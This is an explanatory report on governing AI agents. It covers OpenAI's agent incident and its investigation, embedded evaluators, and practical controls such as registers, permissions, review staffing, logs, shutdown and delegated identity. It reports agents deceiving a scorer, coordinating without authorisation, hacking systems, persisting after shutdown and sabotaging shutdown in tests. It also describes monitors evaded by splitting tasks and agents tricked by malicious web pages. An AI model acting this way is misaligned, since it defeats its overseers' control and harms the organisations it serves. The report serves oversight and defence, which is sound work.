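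Some of these measures were still plans when OpenAI published them on 26 August. It was building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once, and to end a run automatically if nobody answers a page. It had also paused one kind of training on the models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. This is weak evidence that it would catch the next incident, because the company used its investigation of this one to make its monitors better at catching the same behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, one of the outside investigators, had to rely on AI models to analyse the logs and found that their analysis often missed key details or was wrong. Kahn takes this as a reason to doubt chain-of-thought monitoring, and would prefer real-time network monitoring and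 strict limits on access.

Greenblatt's experience is more relevant to explaining an incident than to detecting one. A monitor can raise a useful alarm without detecting the whole plot, but the people who get that alarm may be unable to work out in half an hour what a thousand agents are doing, even with AI help. OpenAI's rule is a sensible response because it calls for a pause when people can't tell what is happening, provided that staff follow it even when a pause is expensive.

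### What the outside investigators could examine

Two METR employees and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, though they had originally planned for two days. They received the messages from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators looked mostly at the last week. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the topics not covered included the message boards in training since May, the continuing attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and remedies. Outsiders therefore examined what the agents did, but the account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

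The terms gave the investigators some independence. They took no payment, although they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators could describe the terms of their work and say in the report whether important material was missing. They also acknowledge a non-financial conflict of interest. They knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

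Kahn also notes that OpenAI did not give the investigators access to the internal model that did most of the hacking, and that it had not kept about 10% of the logs of the agents' activity. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. Mowshowitz objects that the technical report does not describe employees' reasoning for letting the runs continue. He also points out that OpenAI wrote in its blog post that early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, but used "could" in the technical report's version of the sentence. Unlike "should", "could" does not admit a mistake.

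Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network compares the arrangement to an air crash inquiry in which the aircraft's manufacturer is allowed to limit the scope. Kahn concludes that a regulator should have the power to investigate such incidents and compel companies to hand over evidence. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents. Those requests could eventually reveal more about the decisions of May and June than a voluntary investigation can.

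### A planned run of 1,000 agents

Anthropic published a very different case in November. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a run in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One agent led the other 999, and they finished in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. The first such proof, in September, took dozens of agents 11 days with a researcher's direction. The new proof was a seventh as long. Anthropic kept the agents off the internet, screened their actions before they took effect and had a separate monitor review them.

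Martin and colleagues call this a toy experiment, and the task was unusually easy to supervise. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so an agent gains nothing by pretending to have finished. Few other tasks can be checked so reliably, and OpenAI's agents put most of their effort into deceiving a scorer. Anthropic also knew the task was possible. It gave the agents 60 statements to prove, ending with the theorem, along with 47 smaller results it had already proved. At OpenAI, by contrast, the trouble occurred mostly in exercises that no model had ever solved.

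All 1,000 agents also worked for one principal towards one goal, and they had an approved shared database for communicating, so supervisors could know where to look for their messages. An agent on the open web meets unfamiliar agents whose principals have other goals and whose messages may be attacks. Anthropic's experiments with clashing instructions, in which agents locked one another out, are a better guide to that situation than a run in which every agent works towards the same proof. The November run shows that a developer can coordinate 1,000 agents on a well-defined job, but one success cannot show how often a run of that size would go wrong.

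### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators had raised concerns before July about developers' control of their own agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the assessment found that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission.

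Outsiders have often tested a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. The behaviour arose much earlier in development, and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. Apollo, which tests models for deception, therefore wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

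Anthropic has gone furthest towards this. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR staff employee-like access. Six of them work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

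Those removals can be large. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Because METR had the right to disclose the redactions, readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

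METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report shows more clearly what outside access can add. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, as low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

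The contents list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* shows that even the public version disclosed a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. So both Anthropic and OpenAI had monitoring that did not cover some of their agents. METR's reassurance also depends on limits to the models' abilities, and each new release may weaken those limits.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. Apollo's agreement lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for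 behaviour such as deception.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. In May, an evaluator with an employee's access might have heard about the message board from the team that saw it, whereas one with a fixed list of questions could easily have missed it.

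Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that even full access would be enough. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. METR's willingness to publish criticism of Anthropic is some evidence of independence, but it does not answer the point about authority. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators who would check safety practices and report incidents. An evaluator who saw another alert like the one on 27 June could report it, but the company would still decide whether to stop the run.

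### Thresholds for groups of agents

Major developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, AI safety experts said after the July incident that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. That level describes what a model can do, and no major developer appears to have published a threshold for what a group of agents can do together or a limit on how many may run at once.

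Anthropic's August risk report has a similar gap. Its three main subjects are misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Groups of agents could worsen any of these risks but are not a separate subject in the report.

Few of the tests that developers publish involve teams of agents, so a threshold for models may not be enough to cover groups. It could be enough, since every group runs on some model, if developers measured a model's abilities by testing the strongest team they could build from it. METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Safeguards designed for one agent can also miss what a group is doing. Anderson cites the GTG-1002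 hacking campaign, in which Anthropic's monitoring failed because the attackers had split the harmful work among several agents.

OpenAI's planned trigger for unauthorised coordination is the closest thing to a threshold for groups of agents. Staff would use it to decide when to respond to a run already under way, whereas a framework's threshold also determines which safeguards must be in place beforehand. A framework threshold based on the size of a planned team would have missed the July incident, because OpenAI believed it was running tens of thousands of separate agents. The count would have to include every agent that could reach another, even those the developer meant to keep apart.

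## Deciding what an organisation's agents may do

Few organisations will ever run a thousand agents at once, but a shop, hospital or public office can have a smaller version of OpenAI's problem if nobody has counted its agents or reviewed their permissions. Its managers can fix much of this themselves because they decide what their own agents may access.

Several guides to these decisions appeared in 2026, but none is law. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) revised its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from cyber-security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The University of California, Berkeley, published a risk-management profile for agents in February. PPC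 Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) summarises the profile, and Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) criticises it.

### Listing the agents

Many agents arrive in an organisation without anyone deciding to acquire them. Reid and colleagues observe that suppliers are building agents into everyday office software, so non-technical staff get them by default. A hospital's email, scheduling and records systems might each gain an agent in an update. Staff may also install personal agents such as OpenClaw, which IMDA advises keeping off work devices that hold sensitive data.

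Asking each department which agents it uses is a quick way to start a list, but it misses those that staff don't recognise as agents. A slower method is to give access only to listed agents. IMDA recommends issuing every agent's identity and permissions from one central system, and the Five Eyes guidance recommends refusing access to any agent that is not on the register. IT staff must first find and replace the shared passwords and keys that agents already use. Unlisted agents then stop working, which gives their users a reason to report them.

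This method misses agents that run inside a supplier's product and use the product's own access. The manager has to ask the supplier about these. According to PPC Land, the Berkeley profile says buyers should require suppliers to disclose how autonomous their agents are. Any register also goes out of date, so the Five Eyes guidance recommends comparing it periodically with the agents actually running. OpenAI found another copy of its model six days after it thought it had shut the model down.

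An American bank's existing list of models may not include its agents if the bank keeps the list only to satisfy federal guidance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that the guidance issued in April leaves generative and agentic AI outside the scope of model risk management.

### Finding out which outside agents they can meet

In August 2026, ABC News reported that a customer's AI assistant had booked classes at an Australian gym further ahead than the gym allowed. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports that the assistant changed the booking system without its user's approval and removed another customer from a waiting list, a change it could not reverse. The gym's system had accepted a change that broke the gym's own limit on advance bookings. This kind of failure can happen to a business that uses no agents itself.

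Managers therefore need to list the ways a stranger's agent can reach each system, such as contact forms, email, booking pages and shared documents. IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which staff map the whole workflow and follow untrusted data through it. In the shop, a sentence in a customer's message might pass from the returns agent to the warehouse agent and end up in the instructions for a courier. The map shows where the shop needs to check the text before an agent acts on it.

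The organisation can then decide how much contact to allow. By default, the drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, confines agents in purchased software to the supplier's own product. Staff lose some of the convenience of agents that work across products, but the company avoids combinations that nobody has fully tested.

Stability Solutions, a blockchain company with 26 internal agents, uses stricter controls for the one agent that outsiders can talk to. Employees read outsiders' messages before the agent receives them, and the agent has a separate memory containing only selected information. Stability expects to stop checking messages as the agent improves, and having employees read every message would be impractical for a shop that deals with ten thousand customers' assistants. The internal agents choose what goes into the separate memory, so a misjudgement by one of them could expose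 a trade secret.

The Five Eyes guidance is most useful when an organisation knows the other agents. It recommends that agents prove their identities to one another with cryptographic keys. The shop could require this of its own agents and perhaps of its suppliers' agents. But keys don't help with a customer's AI assistant that fills in the contact form exactly as the customer would.

### Choosing the tier and the tasks

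A manager can assign each system to a tier based on the least governed agent that can reach it. If the returns agent deals with two suppliers under contract but also answers a public contact form, it belongs in the open tier.

Splitting a system can keep its most powerful parts away from strangers. The shop could have one agent read customers' messages and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the order number and a reason chosen from a list. A second agent, which can pay refunds, would see only the form. IMDA recommends structured messages between agents because free text can carry unintended instructions. The drawback is that customers whose problems don't fit the form have to wait for a person.

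The guides differ on which tasks organisations should give to agents. The Five Eyes guidance restricts agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which in a hospital would exclude most work that involves patients' records. It also suggests that organisations consider whether they could simply drop a repetitive process. IMDA lets organisations weigh the risks themselves, using factors such as whether staff can reverse an action and whether the agent has contact with outside systems.

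Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, turned similar factors into a rule when it replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits some of them afterwards. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. People handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

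These scores depend on what counts as reversible. Staff can undo a password reset, but if the reset gives an impostor access to an account, staff can't undo what the impostor reads before anyone notices. If outsiders' agents can submit requests, the organisation needs to consider what they could do with the result.

Some organisations also rate each agent by its autonomy. The Berkeley profile uses six levels and, according to PPC Land, calls for emergency shutdown and comprehensive logs at the top two. Ratings like these can mislead when agents supervise other agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which IMDA cites, defines levels by the user's role, from operator to observer, and allows the user to be an AI. An agent's rating could therefore imply close supervision even if no person supervises it.

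### Setting permissions and spending limits

A shop can tell its returns agent never to refund more than $100, or it can build a payment tool that rejects larger refunds. IMDA prefers limits built into the software because agents can forget instructions and outsiders can bypass them.

One of IMDA's case studies shows the same approach applied to the information an agent reads. The Singapore company Cyber Sierra was building a system to answer security questionnaires, and early versions gave inaccurate answers when they used expired documents. The developers organised the source material so that the system received only current documents, rather than relying on instructions to ignore old ones.

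Both government guides recommend giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. IMDA adds that a person should not be able to give an agent more authority than the person has. The Five Eyes guidance recommends checking permissions at every request, because a check made only at start-up may be out of date by the time the agent acts.

These rules also help prevent confused deputy failures, in which one agent gains access it shouldn't have through another agent's permissions. If a nurse's AI assistant asks the pharmacy's agent for a patient's record, the pharmacy's agent should check whether the nurse is allowed to see it, not just whether the pharmacy is.

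Spending limits also need to cover the whole group of agents. With a limit of $50 per refund, a thousand successful requests overnight could cost the shop $50,000. A daily limit of $2,000 would stop the agent after 40 refunds of that size. But if the agent can start nine copies of itself and each has its own daily limit, the ten together can spend $20,000 a day, so they all need to draw on one budget. The shop must also decide what happens when the budget runs out, because a busy day or a deliberate flood of claims could leave honest customers waiting.

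A spending limit is easier to set when the organisation knows roughly what it should spend. At the data company Terminal 3, the human resources director authorises a payroll agent before each monthly run. The authorisation lists the records the agent may use and caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks each action against these limits, and the agent never sees salaries or bank details.

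The organisation should then try to get around the limits it has set for its agents. City Developments, a property company in Singapore, had consultants log in to its system through seven accounts with different access rights and ask indirect questions about information each account was not supposed to reach, such as a hotel's revenue. The consultants also gave the system partly correct guesses about its hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest. A company whose agents work together should repeat such tests with one agent questioning another. IMDA recommends including a case in which an attacker has compromised one of the agents.

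### Deciding which actions need approval

A person can approve an action in advance, watch the agent and intervene, or check its work afterwards. Approval in advance can prevent harm but makes the agent wait. Checking afterwards takes less time and is suitable for mistakes that staff can correct.

IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The Five Eyes guidance adds that designers or operators must decide when approval is necessary. If the agent decides, it can mistake an action for routine and proceed without review.

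The Berkeley profile suggests checkpoints after a set period of unsupervised activity or a set number of operations. Stanford Law School favours approval before specified actions, because an agent may search, delegate and act so quickly that it has made the important decisions before it reaches a checkpoint. This is a good argument against relying on such checkpoints alone. But according to PPC Land, the profile also calls for approval of external communications and for checks on an agent's plan before it acts.

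Reviewers also need requests they can understand. Tencent's coding agent explains complex commands in plain language before asking an engineer to approve them. Some approvals last for one session, while others are permanent for a project or type of command. Permanent approval saves the engineer time but could let a harmful command through because it resembles a safe one. The software can therefore require approval again when a command looks suspicious.

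### How many reviewers an organisation needs

Suppose a company has 200 agents that each take 300 actions a day, or 60,000 in total. Its monitoring software flags 1% of these, or 600 a day, for human review. At five minutes each, the reviews take 50 hours, so the company needs nine reviewers if each can spend six hours a day on them.

If the agents start giving one another tasks, they may take three times as many actions to serve the same customers. The company would then have 1,800 cases a day and need 25 reviewers. Cases may also take longer because reviewers have to read several agents' logs. At eight minutes a case, the company would need 40 reviewers.

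Even then, reviewers see only the actions the software flags. Suppose 5% of the original 600 cases are errors, so reviewers can catch up to 30 a day. If one in a thousand of the 59,400 unflagged actions is wrong, about another 59 errors go unseen each day. Checking 100 random unflagged actions a day would take more than eight hours and find about one error every ten days.

The company could review only a sample of the flagged cases. Checking one in five of the 1,800 would take five reviewers instead of 25, but if 90 of the cases are errors, the reviewers would see about 18 and miss about 72. Sampling is better at finding repeated faults. If an agent makes the same mistake 20 times, there is about a 99% chance that at least one will be in the sample, but a mistake that happens once has an 80% chance of being missed. Sampling therefore suits small refunds better than changes to a patient's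 medication.

Automated checking could cut the number of reviewers by the same amount with fewer missed errors. If a checker clears 80% of the 1,800 cases, 360 are left for people to review, and the company again needs five reviewers. If the checker wrongly clears a tenth of the 90 errors, nine get through and reviewers see the other 81. The company must pay for the checker and keep testing it, and an outsider's assistant may find wording that gets past it.

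The Five Eyes guidance recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also review those with high stakes. Agents built on the same model may miss the same errors, so an organisation should test them with planted errors before relying on their agreement.

Narrower permissions can shrink the review queue or just move the work elsewhere. Suppose half of the 1,800 cases are refunds above $100. If the company stops agents from paying these, the remaining cases need 13 reviewers. But if staff then spend ten minutes on each large refund, the company needs another 25 people, for a total of 38. The restriction saves labour only if a simple rule can replace the review. For example, a payment tool might allow a large refund only if it goes to the original card, doesn't exceed the price paid, and follows a warehouse scan confirming that the goods have arrived.

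The company also has to check that reviewers are examining each case properly. IMDA suggests tracking how quickly they respond and how often they reject or change an agent's action. At five minutes a case, a reviewer can handle 72 cases in six hours, so someone who clears 200 in that time is spending less than two minutes on each. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret because it may mean that reviewers approve by reflex or that the agents make few mistakes. The company can plant errors to help find out which. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when no reviewer is available, so a company whose agents work overnight must either have reviewers on duty at night or accept delays.

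### Naming an answerable person

Each of a company's agents needs a named owner, as each of a developer's training runs does. A committee can set policy, but it would make a poor owner because an agent may do a lot of damage before the committee meets. The head of the department that uses the agent can recognise a bad result, and the technical team knows how to change the software. In another of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore holds the owner of the business use accountable for a report-drafting system, while a technical team builds and monitors it. Employees must review the drafts they use.

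When agents interact, an organisation needs someone with the authority to settle conflicts between them, as well as an owner for each agent. IMDA gives the example of a customer-service agent that offers refunds to resolve complaints while a revenue-protection agent blocks them. Both agents may be doing what their owners want, so the conflict is between the two departments. The simplest solution is to name an owner for the whole refund process.

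An agent bought from a supplier needs an owner inside the organisation too. The owner must know whom to call at the supplier and be able to cut off the agent's access without waiting for the supplier to respond. IMDA recommends that contracts make clear who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. If the supplier won't provide enough information or control, the organisation can choose another product or keep the agent away from sensitive data.

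### Keeping records that can trace a fault

Staff investigating a wrong refund need to follow the request through every agent that handled it. The Five Eyes guidance recommends a unified log of exchanges between agents, kept where the agents cannot alter it. If each request has a shared reference number, staff can connect its log entries without guessing from timestamps. IMDA also recommends recording whether an agent acted independently or for a particular person.

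Investigators need a log of what an agent received and did, because the agent may respond differently if the request is repeated later. The agent's written reasoning can also help explain what happened. In a trial by Google and Singapore government agencies, an agent that helped with applications for social assistance often included unnecessary personal details. Its reasoning showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to include all the information it had, which helped the testers see what to change in its instructions. But IMDA warns that such reasoning may not faithfully explain an agent's actions, so investigators need the log as well.

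Complete logs are expensive to search and can endanger privacy. PPC Land reports that the Berkeley profile recommends logging only what safety, security and accountability require, encrypting it and limiting how long it is kept. A hospital has to balance these limits against the chance that a mistake will come to light months later. It could keep a short record of consequential actions for longer than the full text of agents' conversations.

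The shop can make an agreement that requires a supplier to keep matching records and share them when a fault involves both organisations, but it has no such agreement with the company that provides a customer's assistant.

### Planning how to withdraw an agent

A manager can remove one of an agent's permissions, pause the agent or shut it down. Removing a permission keeps the rest of the service running and makes sense when staff know which part is faulty. If they don't know, stopping the whole agent is safer. The Berkeley profile recommends partial or complete shutdown, depending on how severe the problem is, and an investigation before anyone restarts the agent.

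Shutting down one agent may leave others, including any it started, working on its instructions. Stanford Law School criticises the profile for overlooking this. If the shop stops its returns agent, the warehouse agent may still send couriers, and a copy that the returns agent started may still issue refunds. The shop therefore has to withdraw access from every agent in the chain and cancel any pending actions.

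The switch should also be outside the agents' control. The profile cites tests in which models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms 79 times out of 100. Cancelling an agent's access to the payment system stops it from making payments even if it ignores an instruction to stop. Credentials that expire after each job add protection if staff overlook a copy.

Someone then has to do the agent's work. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to run a process by hand once agents have taken it over, and recommends training to maintain those skills. The Five Eyes guidance recommends keeping an earlier version of an agent that is known to work and testing incident response in advance. In a rehearsal, the shop could withdraw its returns agent for a morning, time how long it takes until no agent can pay a refund, and count the half-finished returns that staff have to complete.

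An agent launched gradually is easier to withdraw because fewer people depend on it. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own employees and kept the agents away from critical systems. It also blocked them from connecting to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol while it built central logging and a list of approved servers. It began extending access to other agencies only after this first phase.

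Managers also need to revisit these decisions when a system changes. IMDA recommends a review after changes such as a model update, a new tool or a new use for the agent. With purchased software, the supplier may make such a change, so the contract should require the supplier to give notice. A customer's assistant can also change overnight, and the shop may find out only from a shift in the requests it receives.

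### How far organisations have got

The published evidence shows that some organisations use these methods, but not how common they are. IMDA's case studies describe working permission limits, approval steps and staged launches. The organisations that agreed to describe their systems are probably better prepared than most, and the case studies rarely report how often a control failed. Neither government guide includes data on how many organisations have a complete register, a named owner for every agent or a shutdown plan that staff have rehearsed.

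The evidence is even weaker for agents that deal with outsiders. Most of the case studies describe a company controlling its own agents, and several of the strongest protections work by limiting contact with outside agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* argues that there is no shared way to describe or compare agents' reliability, so customers, boards and regulators depend on what each institution reports about itself. Even if a bank has good controls, another company whose agent deals with the bank's agent has no standard way to check them.

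## Establishing who an agent is and whom it acts for

A sender claiming to be a customer's AI assistant uses the shop's contact form to ask the returns agent to pay the refund for her boots into a new bank account. Even good controls on the shop's own agent don't help the shop decide whether to believe the sender.

The shop needs to know whether the sender is an AI agent, and which one, so staff can recognise or block it next time. It also needs to know who is responsible for the agent if the request is fraudulent, and what that person has allowed the agent to do. Even a genuine permission may be out of date, because the customer may have stopped using the assistant since granting it.

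### What passwords and ordinary accounts leave out

The customer could give the assistant her password. The shop would see a login from her account and know whom to contact about a problem, but it couldn't tell her apart from the assistant. The shop also wouldn't know what she had allowed, because the password lets the assistant do everything she can do, including changing her delivery address. She could end the assistant's access by changing the password, but this would also cut off any other program that uses it.

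*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in online, calls this impersonation and recommends explicit delegation instead. The customer would approve a token, a piece of data that the assistant presents in place of a password. The token would identify both her and the assistant, and she could limit it to returns. The shop would then have a record that the assistant made the request on her behalf.

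Businesses have a similar problem with service accounts, which are accounts set up for software. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a company that gives a purchasing agent an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed the agent's authority, and the agent has also changed suppliers' bank details. The account lets the agent into the system but doesn't identify anyone responsible for the agent or limit what it can buy.

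*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the secret codes that software uses to access a service. If five agents share a key, the key doesn't show which one is making a request, and the company can't block one agent without blocking the other four.

The shop learns less from other familiar checks. A CAPTCHA, the test websites use to keep out bots, can't identify which bot is visiting, and bots have become better at passing it. An internet address can change, and several people may share one.

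### Giving each agent an identifier

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate ID for every instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one conversation or task, with its own user and history. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one. The simplest identifier would have two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. The ID would also contain or link to information such as the developer's documentation, past incidents and the IDs of any agents the instance created.

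Those links could help when somebody splits a harmful task among several agents. In one of the paper's scenarios, a scammer's agent starts several others, possibly through different companies, and each makes fraudulent phone calls. The telephone company records their IDs, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might also be able to do this with internet addresses, so the IDs might only save them time.

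An ID is of little use if others can fake it. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the shop, invent one and attribute it to a reputable company, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption protects against alteration, and the issuer's digital signature exposes an invented ID. To stop an attacker from reusing a genuine ID, the issuer has to tie it to the agent's particular messages. Even a genuine ID may contain mistakes. When the paper appeared, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing the model's safety.

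Somebody also has to keep the records that link agents to the people or companies responsible for them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this to registering cars. Everyone can see a car's number plate, but the owner's name need not be public. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold the name of an agent's principal and release it only for a legitimate reason, such as a lawsuit.

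No general register of this kind exists for agents, and even large organisations struggle to keep their own. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the American government had no unified system for establishing agents' identities across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### The other parts of agent infrastructure

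IDs are one of nine components that *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes. Two others also help with attribution. Identity binding links an agent to a legal person, such as the customer or her employer. Certification lets a third party vouch for something about the agent, such as which tools it can use or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation.

Four components shape how agents interact:

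- Agent channels separate agents' traffic from everyone else's. If a malicious message were spreading between agents, the shop could close its agent channel and keep serving people.
- Oversight layers detect when an agent needs help or is about to do something unsafe, and let a person or a trusted program intervene.
- Communication protocols are shared rules for exchanging messages.
- Commitment devices make promises enforceable. For example, an escrow service could hold the customer's refund until the warehouse has received the boots.

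The last two components deal with harm. Incident reporting lets people and agents report incidents they have seen. This is particularly useful for agents that people run on their own computers, where no company monitors them. Rollbacks undo an agent's actions, much as a bank reverses a fraudulent payment.

Some of these components can be useful to an organisation even if no others adopt them. The shop would benefit from an oversight layer or a way to reverse refunds, but it can't use IDs that customers' assistants don't have. Rollbacks can make people careless, because a developer or user who expects somebody else to undo mistakes has less reason to prevent them.

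Certificates can mislead. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and one study found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. If agents were certified, somebody would need to check the certifier.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature. An agent's ID might therefore help a shop find the person behind a bad refund without giving it a quick way to get the money back.

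### A purchase through two agents

Suppose a furniture company lets its purchasing agent spend €5,000 on supplies. The agent passes the packaging order, with a €500 budget, to another firm's agent that specialises in finding cheap boxes. The box seller has never dealt with the company or either agent.

The company and the agents each have a pair of mathematically linked keys. Each uses a secret private key to sign documents, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A secure purchase could work like this:

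1. The company signs a grant for the purchasing agent. It contains the agent's public key, the €5,000 limit, the permitted purpose, an expiry date and permission to delegate once.
2. The purchasing agent signs a grant for the box-finding agent, with a limit of €500 for packaging until Friday, and attaches the company's grant.
3. The box-finding agent orders boxes for €420. It sends the seller both grants and signs the order with its own private key.
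4. The seller checks the company's signature on the first grant, the purchasing agent's on the second and the box-finding agent's on the order. It confirms that the second grant is no broader than the first, that the order fits within both, and that neither has expired. It then asks the company's server whether the company has revoked either grant.
5. The next day, the company finds that its purchasing agent has been ordering from a fake supplier and revokes the first grant. The second grant depends on the first, so any seller that checks will now refuse the box-finding agent too.

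So the seller can trace the order to the company without having dealt with either agent before. The company can also stop the box-finding agent without knowing it exists.

Scope attenuation is the rule that each grant may only narrow the one before it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used login standard, would require systems to enforce this rule at every step and to check the entire chain. It also recommends time limits and allows organisations to cap the number of steps.

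The arrangement depends on the seller having the company's real public key. A fraudster could create keys under a similar name and produce a chain in which every signature is valid. A trustworthy register of companies and their keys would make this harder. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) reports that organisations are working on ways to verify trust in agents and obtain human approval. They include GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers, and the FIDO Alliance, known for passkeys.

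Spending limits are also hard to enforce because the chain shows how much an agent may spend but not how much it has already spent. The box-finding agent could place €420 orders with three sellers at once. Each seller would see an order below the €500 limit, but the total would be €1,260. As with the shop's refunds, one budget has to cover every agent, so the company or its bank must keep a running total and check it before each payment.

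A thief may also copy an agent's credentials. Many tokens work for whoever holds them. Ruan reports that a data breach at Moltbook, the social network for agents, exposed 1.5 million agents' API tokens. The signature in the third step protects against this kind of theft, because a thief who copies the grants still needs the box-finding agent's private key. If the thief also gets the key, the €500 limit and the Friday expiry contain some of the damage.

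Revocation works only if sellers check for it. To save time, a seller might check once and rely on the result for an hour. If it checked at 10:00 and the company revoked the grant at 10:05, the seller could keep accepting orders until 11:00. The company could issue grants that last only 15 minutes, but its agents would have to keep renewing them and couldn't buy anything if the company's server failed. Neither revocation nor expiry recalls goods that have already shipped.

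The seller's software must also interpret the limits correctly. For example, the company might count wooden crates as packaging while the seller lists them as furniture. Otsuka and colleagues point out that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions, so software can't reliably determine whether one set is narrower than another.

The company's grant forbids the box-finding agent to pass part of its job to a third agent. *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* (Karp, 2026) argues against such bans, partly because an agent that can't pass on a small permission might share its own key instead. The seller would then mistake the third agent's orders for the box-finding agent's, and the company couldn't cut off one agent without the other.

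Finally, a valid chain can't show that an agent is acting sensibly. A malicious web page might trick the box-finding agent into paying €420 for worthless boxes, and the order would pass every check. Otsuka and colleagues say these checks authenticate the container, such as a token or certificate, but not the content, which includes the agent's model, its instructions and the intent behind its next action.

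The five steps are still mostly a design. OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account, handles a single delegation well. But as of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain of agents trace that chain back to a person.

### What the main protocols settle

The box-finding agent and the seller also need a shared way to exchange messages. Two protocols cover the most common connections. One of them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), links agents to tools such as the seller's stock database. It sets out how an agent discovers a tool, calls it and receives the result, and it uses OAuth to control access.

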